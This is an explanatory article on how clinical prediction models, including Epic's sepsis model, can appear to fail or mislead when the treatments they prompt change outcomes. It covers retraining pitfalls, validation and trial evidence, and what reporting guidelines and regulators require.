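In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019), Lenert, Matheny and Walsh describe the opposite problem. The more effectively a model and the treatment it prompts prevent an outcome, the faster the model's performance seems to deteriorate.

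Suppose a model predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Without early treatment, 30% of 1,000 high-risk patients and 10% of 1,000 low-risk patients would develop it, and the model's AUC would be 0.66. Doctors use the predictions to give the high-risk patients fluids and steroids early, which lowers their rate to 10% and prevents 200 cases. Both groups now have the same rate, so the AUC falls to 0.5, which is no better than chance. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC alone might switch it off.

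*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends recording how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If they usually follow it and the predicted events stop happening, the predictions may look wrong because following the advice prevented those events. But the model may also have overestimated the risk from the start, so the hospital still needs a comparison group.

### Retraining on the results

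The usual response to falling accuracy is to retrain the model on recent patients. In the radiotherapy example, the retrained model would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours instead of 40%. Its calibration would be perfect again and its AUC would still be 0.71, which would remove the only warning sign, the poor calibration. The lower forecast would also seem to justify withholding radiotherapy.

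*Feedback loops* gives a similar hypothetical example with ECMO, the heart and lung machine. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance. Such patients die without it, so the model predicts 0% after it is retrained on their outcomes. If ECMO improved enough in the meantime to save some of them, the hospital would have no data showing this.

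Retraining the blood pressure model would undo its benefit. The new version would give both groups a 10% risk, so doctors would stop giving the former high-risk group early treatment, and that group's rate would return to 30%. Retraining the model a second time would raise the group's predicted risk again, and the cycle could repeat.

*AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, an article in a medical newsletter (I.M. Matters, 2023), describes a larger simulation. The researchers used data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate what would happen if doctors acted on predictions of death or kidney injury. After one retraining, the model for death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly rates as low-risk. A new model for death also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital had already been using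 the kidney injury model. These losses depend on how the researchers assumed doctors would respond, so they may be larger or smaller in practice.

In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Akhil Vaid, the simulation's first author, recommends tracking which patients the predictions affected. But leaving those patients out when retraining would bias the new model in the same way as excluding treated patients, because those remaining would mostly be patients whom the old model rated as safe or whose doctors disagreed with it. Lenert and colleagues suggest modelling the outcome and the treatment together, so that a change in treatment is not mistaken for a change in the disease.

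### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies record systems to many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 to warn staff of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but according to Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a 2021 evaluation of nearly 40,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for almost one in five patients. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one case.

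Epic and the Michigan researchers measured the model's accuracy differently. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition of sepsis closer to the US government's and left out scores from after clinicians had intervened. Because they changed both the definition and the timing, the drop from Epic's figures does not show how much of the model's accuracy came from clinicians' actions.

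Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor. A later study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), tested how well the model worked before clinicians acted. Becker's, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, reports that its accuracy was 62% with data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% with data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. An alert is unlikely to help after a doctor has ordered a culture. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that the 53% is how often the model gave the higher risk score to patients who got sepsis, which is barely better than guessing. The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflected doctors' suspicions.

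Epic told Becker's that several organisations had studied the same model in other workflows and found that it improved patients' outcomes. The model's accuracy varied. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems:

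| | Original version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC before patients met the criteria for sepsis | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. In the cases it detected, it was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of clinicians, depending on the health system. This is good evidence that the model does more than repeat clinicians' suspicions, though they may show concern in other ways. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medications and procedures among the model's inputs. In the first hour, the model also needs a complete blood count, which someone has to order. At the Michigan site, the researchers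 excluded 30% of sepsis cases because they met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count.

For a sepsis model, predicting sepsis before clinicians would treat it matters more than predicting it before the patient meets the official definition. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. A model could therefore predict the official onset several hours early and still alert clinicians after they would have started treatment.

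False alarms remain common. A hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that will develop within 12 hours.

The 2026 results may also be partly self-fulfilling. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompted those steps, it could have helped the patient meet the definition, and the alert would then have counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the accuracy. They note that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, and that staff were already receiving alerts from the original version. This makes a large distortion less likely, but the original version's alerts could have influenced the earlier rate too. The study was not designed to measure whether the new model saves lives.

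### What each check can detect

Before testing a model, developers can write down the decision it should inform and the treatment its predictions assume. For the pneumonia project, they might have written "the risk of death within 30 days if the doctor sends this patient home". Anyone who compared that sentence with the data would have noticed that none of the patients had been sent home. Van Geloven and colleagues describe the same mismatch in EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery. Some people suggested using it to decide whether to operate, but its data included only patients who had surgery. Writing down the assumption takes little effort, although it can't show whether the model's estimates are correct.

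Developers also need to check how patients entered the data, since selection can create false associations. They also need to check when each piece of information became available. Lasko and colleagues describe sepsis datasets that include records up to the onset of sepsis for patients who develop it, but up to discharge for everyone else. A model can then use signs of approaching discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, to identify patients who never had sepsis. A careful review can find such leaks, but not unrecorded reasons for treatment.

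Testing the model at another hospital can reveal overfitting, different ways of recording data and patterns that depend on local practice. It works best if the second hospital treats patients differently. The model that predicts an 8% death rate for asthmatics would fail at a hospital that gives few of them intensive care, but pass at one that treats them the same way as the first. Models can also fail for other reasons. The original Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A passing result also goes out of date, because patients and treatments change. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every model has an expiry date, usually unstated.

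A hospital can next run the model silently, calculating scores for current patients without showing them to staff. This reveals which data are missing, how many alerts the model produces, and whether they come before or after doctors act. It also avoids the circularity in the 2026 sepsis study, where the hospitals relied on the alerts and so could not feasibly test both versions silently. But silent running would not have exposed the asthma problem, because doctors would still have sent patients with asthma to intensive care, and their survival would have matched the model's low risk scores.

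Only comparing care with and without the model can show whether the model helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly gives some clinicians or hospitals access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the rest. If the same doctors treated both groups, what they learned from the model's scores could affect how they treated all their patients. Comparing outcomes before and after launch is easier, but other changes in care during the same period could explain any difference.

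MetroHealth in Cleveland, one of the four systems in the 2026 study, had already tested a sepsis alert in a randomised trial. In *Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration* (2022), Tarabichi and colleagues assigned 598 emergency patients to usual care or to usual care plus an alert to doctors and pharmacists. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for usual care. These results are much stronger evidence of benefit than an AUC. But the trial took place in one emergency department and measured the combined effect of the alert and the pharmacists, so a hospital that installs only the software may not get the same result.

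Even a good trial can miss harm to a small group. If 5% of pneumonia patients have asthma and using a model raises their death rate from 8% to 20%, the overall death rate rises by only 0.6 percentage points. A modest benefit to everyone else could offset that increase. Researchers need to report separate results for the groups most likely to lose treatment, and hospitals need to monitor those groups' treatment and outcomes after the trial.

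### What guidelines and regulators ask for

Researchers following TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting studies of prediction models, should describe any treatments patients received and how they handled those treatments in the analysis, where relevant. But they can comply without stating what treatment a new patient's prediction assumes. *Feedback loops* points out that TRIPOD+AI also does not require them to report how acting on the predictions might change the model's later performance.

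Reviewers use another tool, PROBAST, to judge the risk of bias in such studies, and its developers updated it as PROBAST+AI in 2025. Reviewers also use it to check whether a study's patients suit the question. This check could expose the problem with a model built only on hospital patients, if the reviewer realises that the question is about treatment at home. Van Geloven and colleagues want both TRIPOD and PROBAST to include a request for an explicit description of the risk a model estimates, including the role of treatment.

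Hospitals do not always meet even the existing standards. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a 2025 review of models already in use, found that many had a high risk of bias by PROBAST's criteria and many lacked plans for updates. Published assessments of the models' impact were consistently favourable, but hospitals may be less likely to publish failures.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published principles for machine learning in medical devices that call for monitoring after release. It also lets developers describe planned updates when they first apply for approval, so they don't need new approval for each one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues write that the monitoring seems to focus on predictive performance, as does the monitoring that the European Medicines Agency recommends for AI used to develop and monitor medicines. The radiotherapy model could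 pass such monitoring, while the blood pressure model could raise concerns.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addresses feedback more directly. It requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to limit the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This could cover a model that retrains on patients whose care it has changed. But the harm in the radiotherapy example begins before any retraining, and the Act does not require developers to state which treatment a prediction assumes.

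### The cost of waiting

Requiring a causal analysis or a trial for every model would also keep patients waiting for tools that might help them. According to *Feedback loops*, trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the patients, the treatments or the model may have changed. Using ordinary records to estimate what patients' risk would be without treatment requires detailed data and assumptions that no one can fully check. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model* cites research that links each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in mortality. If an alert does speed up treatment, delaying its use for several years could lead to avoidable deaths.

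Some uses need only a forecast of what will happen under current care. Van Geloven and colleagues give the examples of planning care and offering patients psychological support. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* notes that a model may not need an impact study if it only informs people, for example about their chance of a successful pregnancy. The forecast must still be accurate, and people may act on it.

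Retraining is also safer when acting on a prediction does not change the outcome. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. On data from 2018 to 2023, its average AUC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Preparing a bed has little effect on whether a patient needs one, so new admissions remain a fair test of the predictions.

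For models that do affect treatment, the evidence required should depend on what happens when they are wrong. A sepsis alert that prompts an extra examination can waste staff time and lead to unnecessary antibiotics, but patients it misses still receive ordinary care. A hospital could reasonably introduce such an alert in randomly chosen wards first and measure the results as it adds more. Using a score to send pneumonia patients home or deny them ECMO can take away the treatment that keeps them alive, so hospitals need evidence about outcomes without that treatment before relying on the score.
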